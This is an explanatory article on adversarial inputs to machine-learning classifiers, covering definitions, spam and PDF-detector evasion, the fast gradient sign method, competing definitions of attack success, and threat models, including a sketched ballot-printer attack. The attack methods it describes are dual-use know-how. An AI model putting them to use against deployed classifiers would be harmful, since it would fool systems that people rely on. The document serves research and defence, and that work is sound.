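# Adversarial inputs: how they are defined, from misread images to dangerous system states

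## The definition and its origins

An adversarial input is an input that has changed in a way that makes an AI system fail or leads it into danger. In the standard example, an image recognition program correctly labels a photograph as a panda, then labels it as a gibbon after a change too faint for a person to notice. Researchers began studying such inputs in spam filters in 2004. Since about 2013, most research has focused on neural networks, the layered statistical models behind modern image and language software.

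A broad definition comes from the *Adversarial Attack* entry in the Handbook of Trustworthy AI, published by TAILOR, a European research project. José Hernández-Orallo, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Santiago Escobar and Pablo Casares, who prepared the entry, define an adversarial input as any perturbation of a system's input features or observations that "makes the system fail or take the system to a dangerous state". They add that the perturbation is sometimes imperceptible, both to humans and to the system itself. *Paving the way for AI we can trust*, an article from the EU's research news service CORDIS, describes the handbook as an encyclopaedia for non-experts, especially researchers and students.

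The definition covers changes to input features, which are the numbers a program computes with, and to observations, which are data about the world from sensors or other input channels. Suppose the afternoon sun falls on a thermostat's sensor in January and raises its reading to 25 degrees, though the rooms are no warmer. The program works as before, but it receives a false observation, so the heating stays off and the house freezes.

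The perturbation must then lead to a failure or to a dangerous state, and either can occur without the other. A photo album that files a panda under "gibbon" has failed, but nobody is in danger. The thermostat did what its maker intended for a reading of 25 degrees, yet the pipes may burst. The entry gives no test for failure, and researchers have proposed several conflicting formal tests. The word "sometimes" makes the remark about imperceptibility a comment on typical cases, so a perturbation that everybody can see still qualifies.

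The definition does not limit the size of the perturbation or require that anyone intended harm. A lens cap left on a delivery robot's camera would therefore count, and some researchers would see this as a reason to require that perturbations be small.

*Adversarial Attack* takes most of its text from David Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide written for the Alan Turing Institute in London, but broadens the definition. Leslie describes attacks that "maliciously modify input data" to cause misclassification or incorrect prediction. *Adversarial Attack* keeps that passage almost word for word, but only as the "prototypical case", and adds an opening sentence that requires neither malice nor misclassification. The word "attack" in the title is therefore an awkward fit for a definition that doesn't require an attacker.

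The handbook's chapter *Safety and Robustness* probably explains the change. It says that AI has blurred the line between safety, which concerns threats without malicious intent, and security, which concerns deliberate ones, and gives adversarial attacks and data poisoning (the corruption of training data) as examples. It also proposes to study malicious attacks, focusing on those that push a system towards a dangerous situation. A safety engineer who has to keep a machine out of such situations cares more about the bad reading than about who caused it.

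Most researchers use "adversarial input" to mean the changed input as a whole. If x is the original input and δ is the perturbation, the adversarial input is x + δ. The handbook's sentence, read literally, applies the term to δ alone.

### Features, classifiers and the size of a change

A feature is one number in the list that describes an input. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies spam filters, where each feature can be 1 if a certain word occurs in an email and 0 if it doesn't. In a grey-scale image, each pixel's brightness is a feature, so a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 features.

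A classifier is a system that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. For example, a toy spam filter might give three words the weights 2, −3 and 0.5, and use a threshold of 2. An email that contains the first and third words scores 2.5, so the filter marks it as spam. If the sender turns the email into an adversarial input by adding the second word, which is typical of legitimate mail, the score falls to −0.5 and the email gets through.

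An attacker can find such changes in a more complicated system by using the gradient of the score. The gradient is a list that gives, for each feature, the rate at which the score rises as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. For the toy filter, the gradient is the list of weights, (2, −3, 0.5), for every email. For a neural network, it differs from input to input, but a computer can calculate it quickly. The attacker can then use the sign of each entry to decide whether to raise or lower that feature.

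Saying how large a perturbation is takes a norm, a rule that turns the list of changes into a single size. Three are common:

- The l-infinity norm takes the largest change to any one feature. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) it is 0.4.
- The l-2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the root. For the same δ it is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The l-0 norm counts the features that changed at all, here 2. (Mathematicians do not regard it as a true norm, but the name has stuck.)

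The choice matters, because the norms rank perturbations differently.

| Perturbation | l-infinity | l-2 | l-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.17 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The change in the second row is the smallest by the first two measures and the largest by the third. A researcher who limits an attacker to a budget, usually written ε, therefore also has to name the norm. The perturbation set consists of all the changed inputs within the budget.

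### From spam filters to photographs

Early work limited an attacker's changes by what they would cost the attacker. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) began with spammers who had learned to add innocent words to their emails and break up suspicious words with stray punctuation. It modelled this as a game between a classifier and an adversary, who incurs a cost for each change to a feature and gains something when a spam email gets past the filter. The filter adds up the evidence that each word provides, so an email counts as spam by a certain margin, and the adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that closes it. If the margin is 3 points, and one added word removes 2 points and another removes 1, at a cost of one unit each, the disguise costs 2 units. The spammer will bother only if delivery is worth more than that. Dalvi and colleagues note that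 no spammer would alter an email so far that it stopped selling the product.

Earlier work on spam filters assumed that the adversary knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek called that unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn by sending test messages and seeing which were blocked. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and alters the first, feature by feature, until it matches the second. The feature whose change flips the verdict must affect the filter's decision. The simplest version of their cost measure gives every altered word equal weight, so for features that are either 0 or 1 it is the l-0 norm of the change, the number of features altered. For that case they proved that an attacker can get within a factor of two of the fewest changes needed to pass the filter, using a manageable number of queries. This holds even though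 finding out whether one particular word matters can be computationally intractable.

Biggio and Roli (2017) argue in *Wild Patterns* that researchers on deep networks had been rediscovering phenomena already known in the older field. They reject the chronology in many papers that date the subject from the discovery of the same weakness in deep neural networks. The earlier spam papers support their view.

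*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) extended evasion attacks to nonlinear classifiers. The attack starts with a malicious file and changes it in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the classifier's "malicious" score fastest. If a step takes the file beyond a maximum distance from the original, the attack moves it back to the edge of the permitted region.

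They tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, whose features were counts of keywords in the file's structure. Removing keywords tends to corrupt a PDF, so the attack could only add them. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. An attacker who had only 100 sample files, labelled by querying the detector, did nearly as well as one who knew the detector exactly.

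Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, partly because of a weakness in the first attack. Their score is nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones, and the attack succeeded far more often.

The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network labels correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by l-2 norm, that would make the network assign that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method. In one set of altered images, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every one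 an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial distortion does. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial distortions of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero on the model they were built for.

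More surprisingly, the same altered images often fooled other networks too, though the rates varied widely. Digits altered to fool one small network fooled a somewhat larger one of the same design only 6.6% of the time, but even that rate is meaningful, because stronger random noise caused no errors on the larger network. Digits altered to fool a heavily constrained linear classifier fooled the five other models 34% to 76% of the time, but they were distorted more than twice as much as the first set.

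### The fast gradient sign method

Researchers initially guessed that such faint changes fool deep networks because the networks are extremely non-linear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the networks are instead too linear.

The argument starts with a weighted sum in which each feature can change by at most ε, an l-infinity constraint. The sum rises most when every feature moves by the full ε, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative, because no two contributions then cancel. With n features and weights of average magnitude m, the sum rises by ε × m × n. For example, if 10,000 features all have weights of plus or minus 1, moving each by 0.01 in this way raises the sum by 0.01 × 1 × 10,000 = 100.

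With random signs, the same 10,000 changes would mostly have cancelled, and the score would typically have moved by about 1. The l-infinity size of the perturbation stays at 0.01 however many features there are, but its effect grows with the number of features, which is very large for images.

A neural network is not a weighted sum, but near any given image its behaviour may be close to one. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers choose components that behave in nearly linear ways because they are easier to train. If so, the recipe for the linear case should carry over, with the gradient in place of the weights. This is the fast gradient sign method:

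δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, which measures how badly the network does on image x when the correct label is y, and θ is the network's learned parameters. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is ∇ₓ J. The attacker computes this gradient once, keeps only the plus and minus signs, multiplies them by ε and adds the result to the image. In practice, the attacker also clips any pixel value that has left its valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

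The panda example comes from this paper. The photograph came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. With ε set to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, the network GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph a gibbon with high confidence.

On MNIST, each pixel could change by far more, up to a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this was acceptable because these images are essentially ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. After a single step of the method, one type of neural network misclassified 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The error rate of a simple linear model that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

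The linear model's failure is the stronger evidence, because non-linearity cannot explain it. The success of such a crude attack on deep networks shows that they are linear enough near ordinary images for the attack to work, but it does not rule out other causes.

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on altered digits alongside the originals, and its error rate under the same attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Twelve years later, the problem is smaller but unsolved. In an April 2026 copy of the public leaderboard RobustBench, the top model for sorting small photographs into ten classes labelled 93.68% of clean images correctly, but only 73.71% under a standard set of four attacks with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, eleven classifiers listed in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were between 38.8% and 53.6% accurate under attack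 with a budget of 4/255.

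## What counts as a mistake

The handbook's definition requires that the system fail. A classifier fails when it gives the wrong label, but changing the input can also change which label is right. Suppose someone adds strokes to a handwritten 3 until it is clearly a 5. A classifier that read the original as a 3 and reads the new image as a 5 is correct both times, even though its second answer doesn't match the original image's label.

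Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare the new prediction with. Let x be the original input and x′ the changed one. The classifier h gives them the labels h(x) and h(x′). The ground truth c, which always returns the correct label, gives c(x) and c(x′). An attack succeeds under each definition if:

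- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier has changed its answer.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The new answer differs from the correct label of the original input. The name reflects the idea that x′ is a damaged copy of x, whose label the classifier should recover.
- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The new answer is wrong for the input that the classifier actually received. The error region is the set of all inputs on which h and c disagree, and the attacker has to push x into it.

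Each definition comes with two measures. The adversarial risk at budget ε is the probability that a random input has a successful x′ within distance ε. Robustness is the average distance from an input to its nearest successful x′. For the error region, with d(x, x′) as the distance, they are:

Risk(ε) = Pr[some x′ has d(x, x′) ≤ ε and h(x′) ≠ c(x′)]

Robustness = E[smallest d(x, x′) for which h(x′) ≠ c(x′)]

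Replacing c(x′) with h(x) gives the formulas for prediction change, and replacing it with c(x) gives those for corrupted instance. Both measures depend only on whether a successful x′ exists, though finding it may be computationally infeasible.

The three definitions agree if the classifier labelled the original input correctly and the true label stays the same for every x′ within reach. Both conditions hold for the panda, since the network recognised the original photograph and the altered one still shows a panda. The corrupted-instance definition matches the error-region definition if the true label stays the same, while the prediction-change definition needs both conditions to match it. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) points out that many papers never state which definition they use.

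### Ten bits and three answers

To see how far the definitions can diverge, Diochnos and colleagues study rules that accept a string of bits only if certain bits are all 1. In a small case of their set-up, the true rule requires five particular bits to be 1, and the learned rule requires those five plus five irrelevant ones. Each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and distance is the number of bits flipped.

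The learned rule is wrong only when the five relevant bits are all 1 and at least one irrelevant bit is 0. The probability of that is 1/32 × 31/32 = 31/1024, or about 3.0%.

Take the input 11011 01010, with the relevant bits first. Both rules reject it. To change the learned rule's answer, an attacker has to flip all four 0s, which gives 11111 11111. That counts as a success under prediction change and under corrupted instance, even though the learned rule is right, since the true rule also accepts the new string. To reach the error region, the attacker only has to flip the third bit, because the true rule accepts 11111 01010 and the learned rule rejects it.

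The averages over all inputs follow from the same reasoning.

For prediction change, the attacker must flip every 0 among the ten bits, and there are five on average. The input with ten 1s has no 0s but still takes one flip, which adds 1/1024 to the average, so it rounds to 5.00.

Under the corrupted-instance definition, inputs that the learned rule already gets wrong need no flips, and the input with ten 1s needs one. The correct answer for all other inputs is "reject", so the attacker must make the learned rule accept, which again requires flipping every 0. The relevant bits contribute 2.5 flips on average. The irrelevant bits contribute 2.5 × 31/32, or about 2.42, because their 0s need flipping only when the true rule rejects the original input. Adding 1/1024 for the input with ten 1s gives an average of 4.92 flips.

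For the error region, the attacker flips the 0s among the relevant bits, 2.5 on average, and normally leaves the irrelevant bits alone. If the irrelevant bits are all 1, which has a probability of 1/32, the attacker must also flip one of them to 0. The average number of flips is therefore 2.5 + 1/32, or about 2.53.

The gap is wider when the attacker can flip only a fixed number of bits. With at most two flips, an attack succeeds on 56 of the 1,024 bit patterns under the prediction change definition, 72 under corrupted instance and 502 under error region.

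| | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average flips needed | 5.00 | 4.92 | 2.53 |
| Risk with two flips | 5.5% | 7.0% | 49.0% |
| Average flips needed if the learned rule is perfect | 2.53 | 2.53 | infinite |

So a rule that looks fairly safe by the first two measures is two flips away from a mistake on almost half of its inputs. Those measures also mostly count events that are not mistakes here. Whenever the learned rule accepts a string, the true rule does too, so every attack that turns a rejection into an acceptance ends in a correct answer.

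Ordinary learning can produce such a rule. FIND-S, a textbook algorithm, starts by requiring every bit to be 1, and drops the requirement for a bit when a training example that the true rule accepts has a 0 in that position. Diochnos and colleagues ran it on 100-bit inputs with 7,232 training examples, 500 times for each size of true rule. When the true rule required 20 bits or more, strings that satisfied it were so rare that the learned rule almost always kept all 100 bits. The learned rule was wrong on fewer than one random input in 10,000. Its robustness was about 50 bit flips under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but under the error-region definition it was about half the size of the true rule, or roughly 10 flips for a true rule of 20 bits.

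The error-region definition also makes it possible to prove that attackers can cause real mistakes, not just changed answers. Diochnos and colleagues proved that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of uniformly random strings of n bits, an attacker who may change about 1.17 × √n bits (about 117 when n is 10,000) can raise the error rate to 50%. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the result, with weaker constants, to many other kinds of input. They left open whether it covers photographs.

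### The perfect classifier

The bottom row of the table is the strongest argument for the error-region definition. If the learned rule is identical to the true one, no x′ can make it err, so its error-region risk is zero and its robustness is infinite. Under the other two definitions, the same rule counts as wrong when its answer changes, even though the correct answer has changed too. Its robustness is then 2.53 flips, and an attacker with five flips succeeds on every input.

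The error-region definition is hard to apply in practice because a researcher who alters a test image has a label for the original but usually none for the altered version. Wang and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition for this reason. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) likewise notes that the error-region definition requires the true label of every point in the perturbation set, while the corrupted-instance definition requires only the labels of the test points. Robust accuracy, the usual benchmark figure, is therefore an estimate based on the corrupted-instance definition. Diochnos and colleagues accept such estimates when the true label of the altered input is unavailable, but want to keep the definition separate from the method of approximating it. Their position seems right, provided that someone checks the approximation.

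*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) proposes a stricter definition, which judges a classifier against a reference such as human vision. A changed input x′ counts as adversarial only if the classifier and the reference agreed on the original input x, the reference gives x′ the same label as x, and the classifier gives x′ a different label. If the classifier was already wrong on x, the mistake is an ordinary error. Diochnos and colleagues summarise the definition in a slightly looser form. In their version, the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions must both hold, so the new prediction must be wrong for both x and x′.

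Suggala and colleagues were responding to a series of results suggesting that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. When two nearby inputs have different correct labels, a classifier that is right about both has to change its answer over a short distance, and the usual definitions count that as a weakness. Suggala and colleagues proved that the conflict disappears under their definition if the reference is as accurate as any classifier can be. Minimising ordinary error plus any multiple of adversarial error then yields a classifier as accurate as the reference. Without the condition that the true label stays the same, the result also requires that the true label almost never changes within the budget. The theorem covers all possible classifiers, so it shows that a good one exists but not that training on limited data will find it.

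The stricter definition leaves out many inputs from which an attacker can get a wrong answer. In the ten-bit example, it counts only one pattern in 1,024 as open to attack, the one with ten 1s, where flipping a single irrelevant bit makes the learned rule reject a string it should accept. Yet with two flips an attacker can produce a misclassified string from 49% of patterns. The stricter definition works well for judging whether a change fooled the classifier, but an engineer who has to know how easily an attacker can get a wrong answer needs the error-region definition.

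### Counterfactual explanations

The choice of definition also underlies a dispute about counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a program's decision. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a bank whose software turns down a loan application. A counterfactual explanation might be that the applicant would have received the loan if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan. An adversarial example might be the same application listing two more pets than she has, a detail the bank is unlikely to check.

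A computer can find both by solving the same problem, which is to choose the x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ · d′(h(x′), y)

Here y is the desired decision, d′ measures how far the prediction is from y, and λ sets how much that distance matters relative to closeness to the original. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed explanations of this kind, called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

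Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent, but argue that they differ in what their features mean to people. Income means something to a loan applicant, while the redness of one pixel doesn't explain why a program classified an image as a building. They reject two other differences that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. The first was that adversarial examples spread tiny changes over many features, whereas a good explanation names a few, but attacks that alter a single pixel also work and explain nothing either. The second was that adversarial images do not belong to any possible world. Browne and Swift reply that such images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

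Freiesleben uses the case of a perfect classifier to argue that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different. Given an image of a 3, one can still search for the nearest image that the classifier labels as a 9. That image is a counterfactual, but it is not an adversarial example, because the classifier labels it correctly. On this view, an adversarial example must receive a different prediction from the original, lie within a distance ε of it and be misclassified. A counterfactual must receive a different prediction and be as close to the original as possible, but it need not be misclassified.

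Requiring closeness helps keep irrelevant changes out of an explanation. Suppose the nearest successful application differs from the original only in salary, and a slightly more distant one also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. If the bank presented the more distant one, gender would look like a reason for the refusal even if it had no effect on the decision. An adversarial example, however, still works if it is further from the original than necessary, and the extra distance can help it fool other models too.

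The two sides are partly using different definitions of an adversarial example. The formula contains no true label, so a search that uses it can guarantee at most a changed prediction. Browne and Swift are right about the search, and their equivalence holds for anyone who defines adversarial examples by a change in prediction. Freiesleben adds the error-region condition, which makes misclassification part of the definition.

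That condition is hard to apply to the loan case. Browne and Swift note that when a program's output determines who gets a loan, there may be no independent truth to compare it with. Even if the true label is whether the applicant would repay, she might lie about her pets, get the loan and repay it in full. She would have tricked the bank into a correct decision, so Freiesleben's definition would not count her application as an adversarial example.

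### When the truth changes and the prediction does not

A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when it should change it. Suppose that it correctly reads an image as a 3, and an attacker then alters the image within the budget. The definitions give different verdicts on what may happen next:

| The image now shows | The classifier reads | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Suggala and colleagues |
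|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | success | success | success | success |
| 5 | 5 | success | success | no | no |
| 5 | 3 | no | no | success | no |
| 5 | 8 | success | success | success | no |

If an image of a 3 is changed into a 5 and the classifier still reads it as a 3, the attack succeeds only under the error-region definition. It also fails under Freiesleben's definition, because the prediction has not changed. Researchers call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples because the classifier is invariant to a change that matters.

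The term comes from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an image classifier that can also run backwards, from output to image. Part of its output determines the label, and the rest has no effect on it. They combined the part that determines the label from one image with the rest of the output from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network's error rate of 29.5% was within the range of the ordinary networks they compared it with.

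Those changes had no size limit, which makes the category less distinct. If the second image is the starting point, the same result is an ordinary adversarial example, because the picture still shows the same thing but the prediction has changed. Without a limit, an attacker could also replace an 8 with an image of another digit that the classifier already misreads as an 8.

When changes to an input are limited in size, robustness to the usual attacks can make a classifier miss changes that alter the correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that assigns every image the same label. This classifier is useless, but it is perfectly robust under the prediction-change definition because its prediction never changes.

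In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested whether real defences have the same problem. For each of 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, a program tried small shifts and rotations to find the closest training image with a different label. It then altered the digit to look more like that image, within a set limit on the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

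| Attack | True label changed |
|---|---|
| Automated, l-0 (about 26 pixels in successful cases) | 55% |
| Automated, l-infinity budget 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, l-infinity budget 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, l-infinity budget 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, l-infinity budget 0.4 | 88% |

The labellers hardly ever disagreed on unaltered digits, so the new labels are not just noise. But the sets are small, and the person who altered digits by hand was trying to change what people saw. The sets can therefore show that such images exist within the budget, but not how common they are.

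The researchers ran several classifiers on the images whose true label had changed. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, and two defended networks never did. At 0.4, the undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defended classifier with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that budget, did so 8% of the time. Networks trained against larger perturbations did worse on these images than networks trained against smaller ones.

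One of the classifiers had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, no perturbation within an l-infinity budget of 0.4 could change its answer from the original label. On the 100 images from the automated attack at that budget, including the failed attempts, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with the labellers 12% of the time, which is close to random guessing. The proof is correct, but it uses the corrupted-instance definition, while people reading the altered digits would judge the classifier by the error-region definition.

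The definitions do not coincide on MNIST at these budgets, although Mahloujifar and colleagues had written that they do in natural settings such as image classification. If an x′ within the budget has a different true label from x, no classifier can satisfy both definitions, because the correct output is the new label under the error-region definition and the old label under the corrupted-instance definition.

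A smaller budget avoids some of these conflicts, but it also leaves out larger changes that a good classifier should ignore because they do not affect the label. A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed an input closer to others with the same label than to any with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had the measure could label every input correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

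## Whether the change must be small

The handbook's definition doesn't limit perturbation size, but most research on adversarial examples does. The limit usually consists of a norm and a budget ε, which *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes as a natural starting point for studying robustness. Researchers call the resulting set of perturbations a norm ball, because under the l-2 norm it is an ordinary ball around the original input. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still uses this convention.

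### Why researchers set a budget

An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and get a new label without exposing any weakness. Rando, Zhang and colleagues say in *Position* (2025) that this is why researchers adopted norms as a stand-in for visual similarity. Defining visual similarity directly would require a formal account of human perception, as Engstrom, Tran and colleagues note in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017).

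A budget is also meant to keep the original label correct, so that nobody has to relabel the altered image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the usual definition relies on this assumption, but the assumption fails for some of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered.

A norm ball is also easy to search with gradients, much as Biggio and colleagues searched for changes to PDF files. The attack is an attempt to solve this problem:

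δ_adv = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that maximises J(θ, x + δ, y)

The symbols are those of the fast gradient sign method. The usual score is the error rate under attack:

Pr[h(x + δ_adv) ≠ y]

The error rate under attack equals the adversarial risk under the corrupted-instance definition if the attack always finds a successful perturbation where one exists. That risk is the share of inputs for which some change within the budget yields a label other than y. Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 unaltered test images and the attack succeeds on another 250. The error rate under attack is 30%, and the robust accuracy is 70%. The first 50 count because a perturbation of zero is within every budget. The score does not measure the effect of changes beyond the budget or how likely anyone is to attack.

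### The case for dropping the limit

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a definition meant for security should not require the change to be small. They were responding to more than fifty papers on defences against small perturbations, many of which cited security as their motivation. One co-author, Ian Goodfellow, had helped make small perturbations the standard test.

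They start from the premise that a security definition has to describe attackers who might plausibly exist. They therefore count as adversarial any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an earlier input.

They then observe that real attackers have very different amounts of freedom, and distinguish five levels:

| Level | What the attacker may submit | Example |
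|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given input, changed so that nobody can tell it from the original | No compelling example found |
| Content-preserving | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious | Anything that seems genuine to people | A television advertisement that triggers a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained | Anything that carries a certain content or function | Spam that advertises a product |
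| Unconstrained | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Someone pirating a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the video past software that looks for copies. Viewers will accept cropping, a wide border or a re-filmed television screen as long as they can enjoy the fight. They want the pirate to succeed, so the pirate has no reason to hide the changes from them.

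At the last three levels, the attacker can build the input from scratch. A spammer who draws an advertisement as an image has no original to stay close to, so a limit on the size of the change can't apply. The handbook's definition also fits these cases awkwardly, because it drops the size limit but still requires a perturbation. An image drawn from scratch is a perturbation only when compared with whatever the filter would otherwise have received.

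Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where attackers would need an altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, because it gives them deniability or more time before someone catches them. But an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can try a visible one, or start from a different input.

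The usual example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a vandal could knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, since the wind also blows them down. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about number plates altered to fool traffic cameras. A misread plate can lead to a human review, so a driver would do better to use a spray that overexposes the photograph, because human reviewers can't read the plate either.

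They add that an attacker may not need to change the input at all. In what they call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for a mistake. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a picture shows a hot dog, fooled it with pictures such as one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume. Many defences against small perturbations raise the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier.

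Goodfellow disagrees with that last point in the same paper. He argues that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method produces only one altered image per original, a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet that image fools most undefended networks. He would choose a model by estimating how often attackers will be present. In one comparison, a defended network that was less accurate on ordinary images was the better choice only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

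### A possible exception: printed ballots

A search that finds no example can't prove that none exists, and Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer candidate. An attacker who controls a ballot printer adds noise to the empty bubble beside candidate A's name, so that a classifier reads the bubble as filled. The noise has to be faint enough that voters don't suspect tampering.

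Suppose B leads A by 50% to 48%, and 2% of voters leave the race blank. On an altered ballot, a vote for A still counts for A, and a blank becomes a vote for A. A vote for B appears to have two marks, and in the worst case officials discard it. On average, 100 altered ballots therefore give A 50 votes and B none, whereas 100 unaltered ballots would give B a two-vote lead. If the noise always fools the classifier, altering about 3.8% of all ballots would erase B's expected lead.

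This attacker must be subtle, but not at the strictest level. Voters never see the clean version of their ballot, so the altered one must look normal but need not be indistinguishable from the original. Gilmer and colleagues call such an input non-suspicious. The threat is also hypothetical, since Kamal and colleagues attacked classifiers they had trained themselves, not any used in US elections.

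Their experiment shows another difficulty with norms, which is that a ranking of attacks on digital images may not hold after printing and scanning. They printed and scanned 144,000 altered bubbles, made under several kinds of budget. Attacks with l-2 and l-infinity budgets worked best in digital form. On paper, the best were l-1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the pixel changes, or l-2 attacks, depending on the classifier.

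### What small perturbations are good for

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm balls are a highly limited model of real threats, but defend them as a minimal test. A system that fails against small perturbations, they argue, will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, because an attacker with more freedom can usually make the small changes too.

Passing a test limited to small changes doesn't show that a classifier can withstand larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues took the best defended MNIST classifier of the time, which nobody had broken within its l-infinity budget of 0.3. They let an attack change the background pixels without limit while leaving the digit and its immediate surroundings alone, and accuracy fell to zero. Even drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused a misclassification after a median of six tries.

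Another argument for norm balls is that they make claims testable. If an engineer says that a classifier withstands every l-2 perturbation up to 1.5, one counterexample refutes the claim. With a claim about "natural-looking" changes, people would dispute what looks natural. Measurements of robustness have not been very dependable, though. Computing robustness exactly is intractable in general, so researchers rely on attacks that may miss successful perturbations, and a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than first reported.

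Searching for the worst case also finds faults that random testing misses. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attack designed to find failures may reveal it quickly.

Small perturbations also tell us something about what a network has learned. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes that a change of label would be trivial if the original and perturbed inputs looked different. When they look identical to a person, the network must be relying on something that people do not use. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), a blog post by the researcher Catherine Olsson, treats such examples as a proof of concept. They show that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on its classifier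 never making obvious mistakes, even if no attacker would use that trick.

These are good reasons to study small perturbations, but not to require smallness in the definition. Goodfellow and his co-authors intended the norm ball as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions did not seem to carry over.

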